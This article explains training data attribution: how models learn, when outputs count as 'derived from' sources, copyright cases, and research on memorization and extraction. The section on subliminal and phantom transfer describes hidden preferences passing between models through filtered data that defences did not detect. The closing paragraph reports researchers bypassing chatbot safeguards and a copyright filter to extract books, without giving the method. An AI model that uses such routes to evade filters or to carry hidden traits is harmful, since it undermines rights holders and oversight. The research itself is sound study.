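# Can an AI model's output be traced to its sources? What "derived from" means when models generalize

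## How training turns documents into a model

Training data attribution means trying to work out which parts of a generative AI model's training data account for a given output. A generative model is a program that writes text or makes pictures. Developers build one by fitting it to a huge collection of existing examples. They use web pages, books and code for language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and captioned images for picture generators such as Stable Diffusion. Authors, judges and AI researchers now regularly ask whether an output is "derived from" a particular source in such a collection. "Source" can mean a single document, a whole work or everything one author wrote, so a claim about a source is unclear unless it specifies which.

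Some AI output can easily be traced to its source. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over outputs in which ChatGPT, given text from a *Times* article, reproduced hundreds more words of it with only scattered changes. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) sets one such output, about New York's taxi trade, beside the original. Most of what these models write doesn't match any document nearly so closely, and the way training works makes it much harder to say what it means for that output to be derived from a source.

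### From documents to weights

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model whose training data included fairy tales will probably rank "time" first after "once upon a". The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, which are numbers called *parameters*, or *weights*.

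*microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reduces that process to 200 lines of code that run on a laptop in about a minute. Large models use the same basic algorithm. The training data is a file of 32,033 first names. Each name is a document and each letter is a token. One extra token marks where a name starts and stops, making 27 distinct tokens. The model has 4,192 parameters, which start as random numbers.

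In each training step, the program picks a name, such as "emma", and has the model predict what follows the start marker, what follows "e", and so on to the end. At each position, the model gives a probability *p* to the letter that comes next, and the program records a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* nears zero. The average penalty over the name is the *loss*. The program then computes the *gradient*, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. (Where the gradient is 4, raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.004.) The program then moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss and takes the next name.

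With random weights, the model gives all 27 tokens roughly equal probability, and the loss is about 3.3, the natural logarithm of 27. After 1,000 steps the loss is around 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 9 percent on the right letter, compared with under 4 percent for blind guessing. By then the model can produce "vialan", "karia" and "kaina", as well as "anna" and "lara". Each step used a single name, so only 1,000 of the 32,033 names in the file affected the weights.

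Commercial developers do the same with trillions of tokens, on thousands of processors running for months. They call this first long stage *pretraining*. Its objective, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes it, is to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta}(w_i \mid c_i)$$

This is the penalty from the names example, averaged over all $N$ tokens of the training text. Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, $c_i$ is the text before it, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights.

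Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Developers turn it into a chatbot by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing to train its existing weights on new data. They first train it on curated conversations instead of web pages. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The training text in this last stage is the model's own output, so some of the text that shapes a chatbot has no outside author.

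### From weights to an output

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. To generate text, the program feeds the user's prompt into the model, picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. When a setting called the *temperature* is near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and higher values give more varied text. The same prompt can therefore produce many different answers. A training document can raise or lower the probability of a sentence, but whether the sentence appears depends partly on chance.

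Image generators called *diffusion* models work differently on the surface. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes how, in training, the program adds random noise to an image in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's text prompt, until an image that fits the prompt emerges. The English High Court described Stable Diffusion this way in its 2025 judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, published by The National Archives. According to the judgment, generating an image needs no training data, though the training data indirectly control much of what the network does.

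### Memorization and generalization

Someone who can recite the national anthem has memorized it and can easily say which song the words come from. If you tell the same person that a small animal in the garden is a blick, they will call two of them blicks without hesitation, even though they have never heard that plural. They learned how to form it from thousands of other plurals, and would have learned it even if any one of those had been missing.

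Language models both memorize and generalize. A model has *memorized* particular training data, loosely speaking, if its weights contain enough information to recover that data. It *generalizes* if it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. The taxi article was memorized. "Vialan" is a small example of generalization, based on regularities that Karpathy lists: names often start with a consonant, "q" and "u" go together, and three consonants in a row are rare.

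*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* notes that if a model were flexible enough to fit any pattern, one could compute the loss-minimizing version exactly. After each string in the training data, it would give every possible next token the frequency with which that token follows the string there. One could trace such a model's output by searching the training data for those strings. But the training objective doesn't specify what a model should predict after strings that never occur in the training data, and most prompts longer than a sentence or two never occur there. A real model's response to a new prompt depends on weights learned from other text.

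### Why no link runs back to a document

Whether a model is as small as *microgpt* or has billions of weights, training uses every document to adjust the same set of weights. Tracing would still be easy if each document changed only its own separate weights.

With the simplest update rule, the weights after $T$ steps are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla L(d_t;\, \theta_{t-1})$$

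where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $\eta$ the size of each step, and $\nabla L(d_t;\, \theta_{t-1})$ the gradient of the loss on document $d_t$. The sum has one term per document and so looks like a ledger. The trouble is the $\theta_{t-1}$ inside each term. The push a document gives depends on where the weights stood when its turn came, and so on every document before it. Leave out the fifth document and all the terms from the sixth onward change too. Real training blurs the ledger further. Developers pool millions of tokens into each step, and the common update rule, Adam, blends each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones. An engineer who logged every update would know what each document did at the moment of its use, and would not know how much of that survived.

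*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on new data, without countermeasures, substantially degrades its predictions on its earlier training data. Mixing the old data back in greatly reduces the damage, but some forgetting remains because the model's capacity is limited.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tracked the memorization of individual items during training. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on encyclopedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each only once. After each tenth of training, they saved a copy of the model, gave it 25,000 short prompts and checked which addresses it produced. Addresses that one copy produced were often missing from the next copy's output, and some of these returned later. Other addresses did not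 appear just after the model had trained on them but did appear several stages later, although no document had repeated them. In some settings, these late-appearing addresses made up as much as a third of the memorization.

To find the cause, the researchers removed everything that shared a name with the address from the training text just before each late arrival, then trained again. Of 177 late arrivals, only 10 still came out. Each such address came from the one document that contained it, in the sense that the string occurs nowhere else, but in most cases the model would not have printed it without later documents about other people with similar names. The effect may be weaker for a novel or a news story, because email addresses share first names and domains more than ordinary prose shares phrases, but the mechanism is not specific to email.

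Arguments about copyright often confuse the absence of a link to a source with the absence of the source's content. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) makes the modest claim that a trained model encodes information about its training data, but doesn't necessarily store the data as a database would. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that when a model has memorized an article, the article is in the model and was not created by the user's prompt. Both can be right, because a model may hold an article almost word for word and still have no entry recording where it came from. It may also print the correct byline, but only because the byline is a probable continuation of the text.

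### Where the source is on record

Many AI products do not rely on the weights alone. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the system searches the web or a user's files and puts the passages it finds into the prompt, which leaves a record of the passages the model was given. Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan explain one version in *Attribution in the Age of AI* (July 2026), an article from Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the widely used open licences. Anthropic's Claude splits retrieved material into chunks, gives each an identifier, and can cite the identifiers as clickable footnotes.

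A footnote of this kind shows that a page supports a claim, but Hardinges and Bejan point out that it does not establish that the page caused the claim, since the model might have written the same sentence from its weights. They also cite a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30 percent of responses from leading search-enabled models credited no source. Anyone with access to the system can test whether a retrieved page influenced the answer by removing it from the prompt and asking again. The equivalent test for a training document is to retrain the model without it.

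### Who asks, and what each needs

Hardinges and Bejan give several signs that demand for attribution is rising. Users expect to click through to the material behind a claim. Buyers in law, medicine and finance increasingly require an auditable trail. In June 2026 the UK's competition authority required Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately. Retrieval can meet much of this demand. Crediting training data is harder, even when a method finds the right example, because the example seldom carries its author's name. According to Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a single web page may combine one person's article with other people's comments and a third party's pictures. Developers also cut long works into pieces and pack short ones together, so one training example may not correspond to one work.

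In copyright cases, courts must decide whether someone copied. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending US lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. A court judging an output needs to compare it with the work and have some reason to think the similarity came through the model. It does not need to attribute a percentage of the output to the work. Showing that the model was trained on the work is not enough. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California federal court dismissed the claim that every output of a model trained on the plaintiffs' works infringes their copyright.

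Judges have disagreed about whether a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics. The High Court in London reached the opposite result on Stable Diffusion. It held, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" picked up in training. Getty took that case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

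Unlike courts, payment schemes have to divide money among many claimants. Some companies already offer payments tied to attribution or citation, and a scheme that covers training data has to quantify each source's share even when the output resembles none of the sources.

Scientists want to know what caused a model's behavior, such as why it repeats a false claim or where it picked up a skill that nobody set out to teach it. Resemblance is a poor guide to causes, because the document most similar to an output may have had no effect on it, and documents that did affect it may share none of its words. For this purpose, it doesn't matter who wrote the documents, and the useful unit to study may be ten thousand documents of a certain kind, which a developer could remove or add before training the next model.

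## Four meanings of "derived from"

The phrase "derived from" has four common meanings, and courts, payment schemes and scientists do not all need the same one. Saying that an output is derived from a novel can mean that the output resembles the novel, that the model copied the novel's content into its weights and reproduced it, that a model trained without the novel would have answered differently, or that the novel deserves a share of the credit. A copied output will also resemble the novel to some degree, but otherwise the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

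### The four relations

Suppose a developer trains a model on a set of documents $T$, and the model answers a prompt $x$ with an output $y$. The source $s$ may be one document or many.

*Resemblance* holds when $y$ and $s$ are alike in some chosen feature, by at least some chosen amount. It does not depend on the model, and $s$ need not be in $T$.

*Copying* requires that $s$ was in $T$, that the weights encode some of its content, and that this content comes out in $y$. If a user pastes a chapter into the prompt and the model repeats it, the model has not copied the chapter from its training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) takes the view that the encoding alone counts as copying, even if no one ever prompts the model for the work.

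*Counterfactual dependence* compares $T$ with the same set minus the source. Let $f(T)$ be some measured behavior of models trained on $T$, averaged over several training runs. It might be the log probability of answering $x$ with $y$. The output depends on $s$ if

$$|f(T) - f(T \setminus s)| > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest change that counts.

*Share* divides a total among sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$ that together make up $T$:

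$$f(T) - f(\varnothing) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{share}(s_i)$$

Here $f(\varnothing)$ is the behavior of a model that saw none of them. Infinitely many divisions satisfy this equation, so a claim about shares also needs a rule for choosing among them, such as the Shapley value from game theory.

### What a claim has to specify

Each kind of claim is true or false only once the person making it has settled five things.

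| | Resemblance | Copying | Counterfactual dependence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of the output | Wording, plot, rhyme, color | Usually exact wording or pixels | Exact wording, a correct answer, or a style | Whatever the payment is for |
| Unit of source | A passage, a work or an author's whole output | A work, in one copy or in all of them | One document or a named group | A list of claimants that covers the data without overlap |
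| Alternative training set | None, though unrelated works show how much likeness is ordinary | One without the work, to rule out other routes | $T$ without $s$, with or without a replacement | Every combination the rule compares, down to none |
| Measure of difference | Longest shared run of words, or a distance between images | How much comes out, and in how many attempts | Change in the output's probability | The same change, plus a rule for dividing it |
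| Threshold | More likeness than unrelated works show | A match too long for chance | More change than between two runs on the same data | The smallest share worth paying |

People rarely specify all five. An illustrator who says a picture derives from her work may mean one drawing or all of her drawings, and she may be referring to the picture's composition or just its palette.

### Three outputs

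Suppose someone asks a chatbot with no web access for the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and it prints the first page word for word. The page resembles the novel. The model also copied it, since the prompt did not supply the words and a full page would not match by chance. Whether the page depends on its source is less clear, because "source" could mean one website or every copy of the novel. Hundreds of websites carry the novel, so a developer who removed one of them and retrained the model would very likely get the same page. A developer who removed every copy would not, unless enough essays and study guides quote the opening. Dividing credit among sources requires choosing between a tiny share for each website and one large share for the novel. It also requires deciding how much credit to give the millions of other documents from which the model learned English.

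Now suppose the chatbot replies that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The sentence resembles thousands of pages, many of them word for word, so resemblance cannot identify a single source. The model has encoded the fact, but nothing in the answer shows which page it copied. Removing any one page from the training data would have no measurable effect, but removing every page that states or implies the fact might leave a model that answers Sydney. Splitting credit equally would give each page a tiny fraction, while crediting each page for the effect of removing it alone would give every page zero. A copyright claim would fail before the question of credit arose, because facts are not copyrightable, a principle the U.S. Supreme Court applied to a telephone directory in 1991.

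Finally, suppose the chatbot writes a limerick about a dishwasher that matches no existing poem. The model did not copy it. Its wording resembles nothing in particular, but its meter and rhyme scheme resemble those of every limerick in the training data. What the limerick depends on varies greatly with the feature we choose. If the feature is the exact words, almost any change to the training data could alter them, because one different token early in the poem changes everything after it. In that sense the limerick depends even on repair manuals and cricket reports. If the feature is that the model can write a limerick at all, no single poem matters, and perhaps only removing all limericks would. A rule for shares will still produce percentages that add up to 100, because it is defined that way, and they will look as definite as the ones for the page of Austen.

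All four relations hold only for the Austen page, and only if the source is the novel in all its copies.

### Measuring resemblance

Resemblance is the easiest relation to check, because it needs only the output and the candidate sources. For text, software can search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the output, as OLMoTrace does for one family of open models. For images, researchers commonly run the output and a candidate source through a network such as CLIP, which turns each into a list of numbers, and compare the lists.

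Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, built a measure that follows more closely how image generators work. For any noisy image $x_t$ from diffusion training, one can calculate the probability that it started out as training image $z_n$:

$$W(z_n \mid x_t) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_n\|^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(-\|x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_m\|^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}$$

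The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. A network that minimized its training loss perfectly would remove noise by steering towards an average of the training images, weighted by $W$, so it could only reproduce those images. Real generators make new ones, and a theory by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli explains this partly by locality, in which the network handles each small region separately and can combine pieces of many images. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the formula to square patches between 3 and 21 pixels wide. For each patch of a generated picture, they added up the scores of the 100 closest patches in each training image. They then summed over the whole picture and averaged over noise levels to get one score per training image.

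They tested these scores by retraining on random halves of the data and calculating the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation between predicted and actual results. On pictures generated by a model trained on celebrity faces, their method scored 13.9 percent, CLIP similarity 3.0 percent, and D-TRAK, which uses the model's gradients, 16.8 percent. In another test they removed the 1,000 training images ranked highest for a generated picture, retrained, and generated the picture again from the same random noise. With a training set of 5,000 small images, the median change in pixels was 8.43 when their method chose the images, 7.68 when D-TRAK did, and 6.68 when CLIP did. D-TRAK was slightly ahead when they measured the change by CLIP similarity instead.

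So a good measure of likeness can predict part of what retraining would show. The correlations are still low, and removing 1,000 images from a set of 5,000 is drastic. Zhao and colleagues also chose their patch sizes by checking which ones best predicted the retraining results, so they used counterfactual evidence to decide which kind of likeness to measure.

Their method never examines a model, so it gives the same scores for every model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues accept this and see it as evidence of a structure shared by all models that generalize from the same data. They describe the scores as a formal version of how people judge which images inspired a picture, and say this kind of judgment applies equally to pictures made by human artists or natural processes. But the formula would also rank images from a collection that the picture's maker had never seen, because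 the weights always add up to one and some image always comes closest. A high score therefore cannot show that a model trained on an image, let alone that the image affected the picture.

### Access and independent creation in US law

In *Feist* (1991), a case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court imagined two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are legally original because the match is a coincidence. The texts would also be identical if one poet had copied the other, so comparing them can't show which happened. The evidence has to come from how the second poem was written.

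Direct evidence of copying is rare, and US courts accept indirect proof. The Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction—Copyright*, a model text for judges in the western states to read to juries, allows a plaintiff to prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar, or by showing that they are strikingly similar. Under *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, the plaintiff can prove access by tracing a chain of events from the work to the defendant, showing that the work circulated widely, or pointing to a similarity so striking that independent creation is very unlikely. Similarity can serve as evidence of copying only because longer and more unusual matches are less likely to be coincidences.

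In a copyright suit against an AI developer, access largely depends on whether the training data contained the work. The Ninth Circuit used to have an "inverse ratio" rule, under which strong proof of access lowered the similarity a plaintiff had to show, but the full court abandoned it in *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020). If the rule had survived, proof that a model was trained on a book would have helped the author win a case over outputs that only loosely resembled it.

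Lawyers call the result of this inquiry *factual copying*, as opposed to independent creation. The jury instructions in *Moonbug Entm't Ltd. v. Babybus (Fujian) Network Tech. Co., Ltd*, published by vLex, also require *unlawful appropriation*, which depends on how much protected expression the defendant took. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) notes that substantial similarity has no widely accepted formal definition. That leaves it unclear how to treat the broad middle range of outputs that resemble a training work in some ways and differ from it in others. Judges also disagree about the test. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* covers a case over a photograph in which a jury applied the court's "intrinsic" test, which relies on an ordinary observer's impression of the works. Two of the appeal judges criticized the test's focus on "total concept and feel" because copyright does not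 protect concepts.

Some scholars would decide independent creation by machines with a hypothetical. On one approach that *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) describes, an output similar to a training work does not infringe if the machine would reasonably have generated it without access to that work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned a related idea into a mathematical condition, *near access-freeness*. For a copyrighted work $C$, they compare the model $p$ with a model that had no access to $C$. In the strictest version, every output $y$ must satisfy

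$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

for some small $k$. If $k$ is 1, the model is at most twice as likely as the access-free model to write any given text. If the access-free model would almost never write a certain poem, neither will the other, even though it trained on the poem.

This tests counterfactual dependence, and copying can occur without it. A poet who traces another's lines has copied them, even if he would have thought of the same lines a week later. Vyas and colleagues themselves open with a 1970 ruling that the similarity must result from the defendant's copying. The result also depends heavily on the alternative training set. A comparison model trained without the novel's own file, but with a hundred fan pages quoting it, may print the same passages, and the original model would then pass.

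US copyright law defines a derivative work as "a work based upon one or more preexisting works" (*Title 17—Copyrights*, govinfo). Its examples include film versions, translations, abridgments and musical arrangements, and the definition also covers "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Revisions and annotations qualify too if, taken as a whole, they are an original work of authorship.

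A loose reading of "based upon" could cover everything a model produces, much as the plaintiffs in *Tremblay* claimed. Artists who sued the makers of image generators made a similar argument in *Andersen*. In 2023, the judge in that case was "not convinced" that a derivative theory could survive without allegations of substantial similarity, according to a passage quoted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

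### Summaries and parodies

Many sources reach a model second-hand. If a developer leaves a novel out of the training data but includes a study guide to it and a parody of it, the model can still recount the plot and perhaps quote a line. Whether its answers derive from the novel again depends on which meaning of "derived from" is used.

Resemblance can fade along a chain. The guide shares the novel's plot, and the model's answer shares the guide's phrasing, but the answer may have little in common with the novel. Copying continues along the chain as long as the words are kept. If the parody keeps the novel's first line and the model prints it, the model has reproduced the novelist's words without training on the novel. Similarly, under Title 17, the copyright in a derivative work doesn't change any protection of the underlying work, so any rights in the borrowed line stay with the novelist.

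Counterfactual dependence can refer to either of two alternatives. In the first, the developer removes the novel's file from the training data, which changes nothing here because the file was never there. In the second, the novelist never wrote the book, so the guide and the parody don't exist either. Retraining experiments almost always test the first, but an author who feels exploited may well be thinking of the second.

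Even in the second case, a skill can depend on its immediate source without depending on that source's own source. Suppose a model reads a textbook and writes practice problems, and a second model learns algebra from them. The second model could not do algebra without the problems, and the first model would have written different problems without the textbook. But if those different problems would have taught algebra just as well, the second model's skill does not depend on the textbook.

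Dividing credit into shares also raises the question of whether part of the study guide's share should go to the novelist. Facts about the model can't determine this, so a payment scheme has to adopt a rule.

### Hidden traits in model-written text

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and one model can influence another through such text without any visible sign. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case of this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model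 as the teacher but never receives the instruction about owls. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl.

Feng and colleagues ran the experiment with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that loves cats. The result depended on the training method. After training on 25,800 lists with all its weights free to change, the student named the cat 3 percent of the time. When they froze the weights and trained only a very small add-on, a technique called *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), the student named the cat 87 percent of the time.

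Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no transfer without such add-ons and concluded that they caused the effect. Feng and colleagues' results undercut that conclusion, because full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly once they used 500,000 lists. In their tests with the larger add-ons, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800 different ones. The preference seems to come from a slight statistical tilt across thousands of lists, so no single list would be worth tracing.

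The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's default instruction ("You are Qwen…") in place. One version of the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers about animals with that instruction and about 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent for the original model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also finds that the effect does not occur reliably for all preferences, models and training choices.

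Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through number lists largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Feng and colleagues tested this with a million lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. A Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. A student built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B named it in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The same data can have a large effect on one model and very little on another, and nobody could predict which by reading the lists.

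A toy experiment that Feng and colleagues repeated illustrates the mechanism. A small network learns to recognize handwritten digits and has three spare outputs that its training ignores. A second network starts from the same weights and trains only to match the spare outputs, on images of pure noise. The second network learns to recognize digits without having seen one, probably because training it to match a network that started from the same weights, on any input, tends to move its weights in a similar direction to the first's.

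In subliminal learning, the student's preference depends on number lists that do not resemble it, so searching the student's training data for "cat" would find nothing. The preference also depends indirectly on a sentence in the teacher's instructions, which was never in that data.

Other hidden transfers leave a faint trace. In *phantom transfer*, the teacher has a preference, such as one for Catholicism, and answers ordinary requests. The experimenters then filter out any answer that refers to the preference. Students from other model families can still pick it up from the remaining answers, and according to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), none of the defenses in the original work could reliably detect it in the data. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 in the Catholicism data contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When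 they generated new data and filtered it with a different AI judge that rejected such answers more readily, students with the smallest add-on named Catholicism about half as often. Part of the influence had therefore come from answers whose link to Catholicism was too weak for the first filter to catch.

### Tracing a distilled model

*Distillation* is training a model on another model's answers to pass on its abilities. AI companies often forbid customers to distill their models into competing ones, so they have a reason to detect it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, try to identify which model a released model was distilled from, using only the text of the released model's answers.

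Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech and counts runs of three to five of these labels. Averaging the counts over 200 prompts gives a profile of each candidate teacher's phrasing. Llama-3.3, for example, often uses headings such as "Step 1", and DeepSeek-R1 often starts with phrases like "Alright, so I have". SCOUT discards the patterns that all the candidates share, then compares the suspect model's distance from each profile with the other candidates' distances from it. This comparison helps avoid linking two models that write alike only because most models do.

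Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. From ten candidates, SCOUT picked R1 for all 12 models on each of four sets of prompts. It also correctly ruled out R1 for the two base models from before distillation. In a controlled test, it identified the teacher of 18 of 19 small student models trained on math answers and 15 of another 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never named another model as the teacher.

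The method relies on resemblance, but it was tested on cases with known answers, so here resemblance is good evidence of a causal link. It identifies a whole model as the source, but cannot show which of R1's answers mattered or which human documents R1 had learned from. With close relatives of R1 among the candidates, SCOUT became much worse at identifying R1.

A second round of distillation can also hide the first. Jang and colleagues took students trained on one teacher's answers and trained them further on another's. In 36 such cases, SCOUT identified the new teacher every time once a quarter of the second round was complete. In a separate set of 18 cases, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates, leaving three, to test whether SCOUT could still identify the old one. Early in the second round it did so in all 18 cases, but by the end it did so in only 6, the number expected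 from guessing. A released model that shows no trace of a teacher may therefore still have trained on its answers.

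## Copying: what memorization and extraction show

Copying is the sense of "derived from" that an outsider has the best chance of proving, because models sometimes output their training text word for word. Cooper and Grimmelmann call it *extraction* when a user deliberately gets a near-exact copy out of a model, *regurgitation* when a model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it, and *reconstruction* when someone recovers one by any means, including those that bypass normal text generation. All three depend on memorization, which happens during training, so a model can have memorized pages that it has never output.

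### Three measures of memorization

The most common test starts from a known training document. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version. The researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from the document, gives the model the first 50 and lets it continue. If the model's next 50 tokens match the document exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Fifty tokens are about 38 English words.

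The test's yes-or-no result can mislead. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at 49 of the 50 positions, but at the remaining position gives it 0.4 and a rival token 0.5. If the program always picks the most likely token, it gets that position wrong every time, and the test records a failure. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots normally do, it prints the whole passage about one time in four.

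Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes or no with that probability. For a passage $z$ of 100 tokens, it is the product of the probabilities of the last 50:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Anyone who has the weights can calculate this without generating any text. The chance of getting at least one exact copy in $n$ attempts is then $1 - (1 - p_z)^n$. Because the probabilities multiply, small differences at each token become enormous differences over the passage:

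| Probability of the right token at every position | Chance of an exact copy in one attempt | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61 percent | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 percent | 135 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 56 million | 39 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,100 trillion | 780 trillion |

Neither test shows how much the model owes to one particular document, since a model may be able to predict a passage without having seen it. *Counterfactual memorization* measures that debt. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined it for a text $x$ as

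$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(\theta_S, x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\left[M(\theta_{S'}, x)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model's performance on $x$, such as the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly. The first term averages $M$ over models trained on random sets of documents that include $x$, and the second over models trained on random sets without $x$.

Suppose a model can perfectly complete an entry from an obscure online diary, the numbers from one to fifty written out in words, and the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* as it appears on one website. If models trained without the diary entry predict 35 percent of its tokens, its score, the accuracy lost by leaving it out of training, is 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65. Models trained without that list of numbers can still count to fifty, so the list scores 0. The Austen page also scores 0 if only that website's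 copy is left out, because models learn the same words from other copies. If every copy is left out, it might score 0.6. An extraction test would report the same success for all three passages.

Zhang and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to estimate these averages. Nobody can afford to repeat a commercial training run that many times, so the evidence of copying by commercial models comes almost entirely from extraction.

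### The odds of a coincidence

Developers rarely publish their training data, so an outsider who extracts a passage usually has to argue from the match itself that the model trained on it. The strength of that argument depends on how unlikely the match would be if the model had not trained on the passage.

We can use the formula for $p_z$ to estimate how often a model that never saw the passage would produce it. Suppose such a model gave the right token a typical probability of 0.5, which is generous because real models do much worse on fiction they have never seen. It would produce a given run of 50 tokens about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts, and a run of 100 words, or about 130 tokens, about once in 10<sup>39</sup>.

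A coincidental match also becomes more likely as the number of comparisons grows. A researcher who tests one named novel checks for one possible match at each step, while a researcher who compares an output with a corpus of ten trillion tokens checks for up to ten trillion. On the same assumptions, the larger search raises the chance of a coincidental 50-token match to roughly 1 percent, but the chance of a 100-word match stays negligible.

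These numbers hold only for text that is hard to predict. A model could complete a multiplication table or a standard software licence without having seen the copy in question. A match also doesn't identify the file that supplied the words, since they may have reached the training data second-hand. But a long match does show that the text was in the training data in some form, and that the weights now encode it. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright and generative AI*, gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given no meaningful input, it printed passages that appear verbatim in its training data. He calls the probability of that happening by chance "astronomically low".

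Ahmed and colleagues tested four models on books that had circulated for years and, as a check, on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after developers had finished collecting the models' training data. None of the models could continue the novel's opening.

### Whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis from 50-token passages to whole books. Because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the researchers could calculate $p_z$ directly. They slid a 100-token window along the full text of each book and recorded the probability at each step.

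The models had memorized little of most books, but the first Harry Potter novel was a clear exception. For about 42 percent of it, Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, would reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, by the novelist Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13 percent. For some books, Llama 3 models had memorized ten times as much as the researchers' initial worst-case estimate, so the researchers tried to generate a whole book from a single short prompt. Using a search method that tracks several likely continuations at once, they extracted nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, and the text was the same every time.

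Extracting text from a commercial chatbot is harder. Outsiders usually cannot see its probabilities, its developer has trained it to converse rather than complete documents, and filters may block copyrighted text. Ahmed and colleagues tested four such systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text. They had to bypass safeguards before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would begin, and they later had to get around Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter on copyrighted text.

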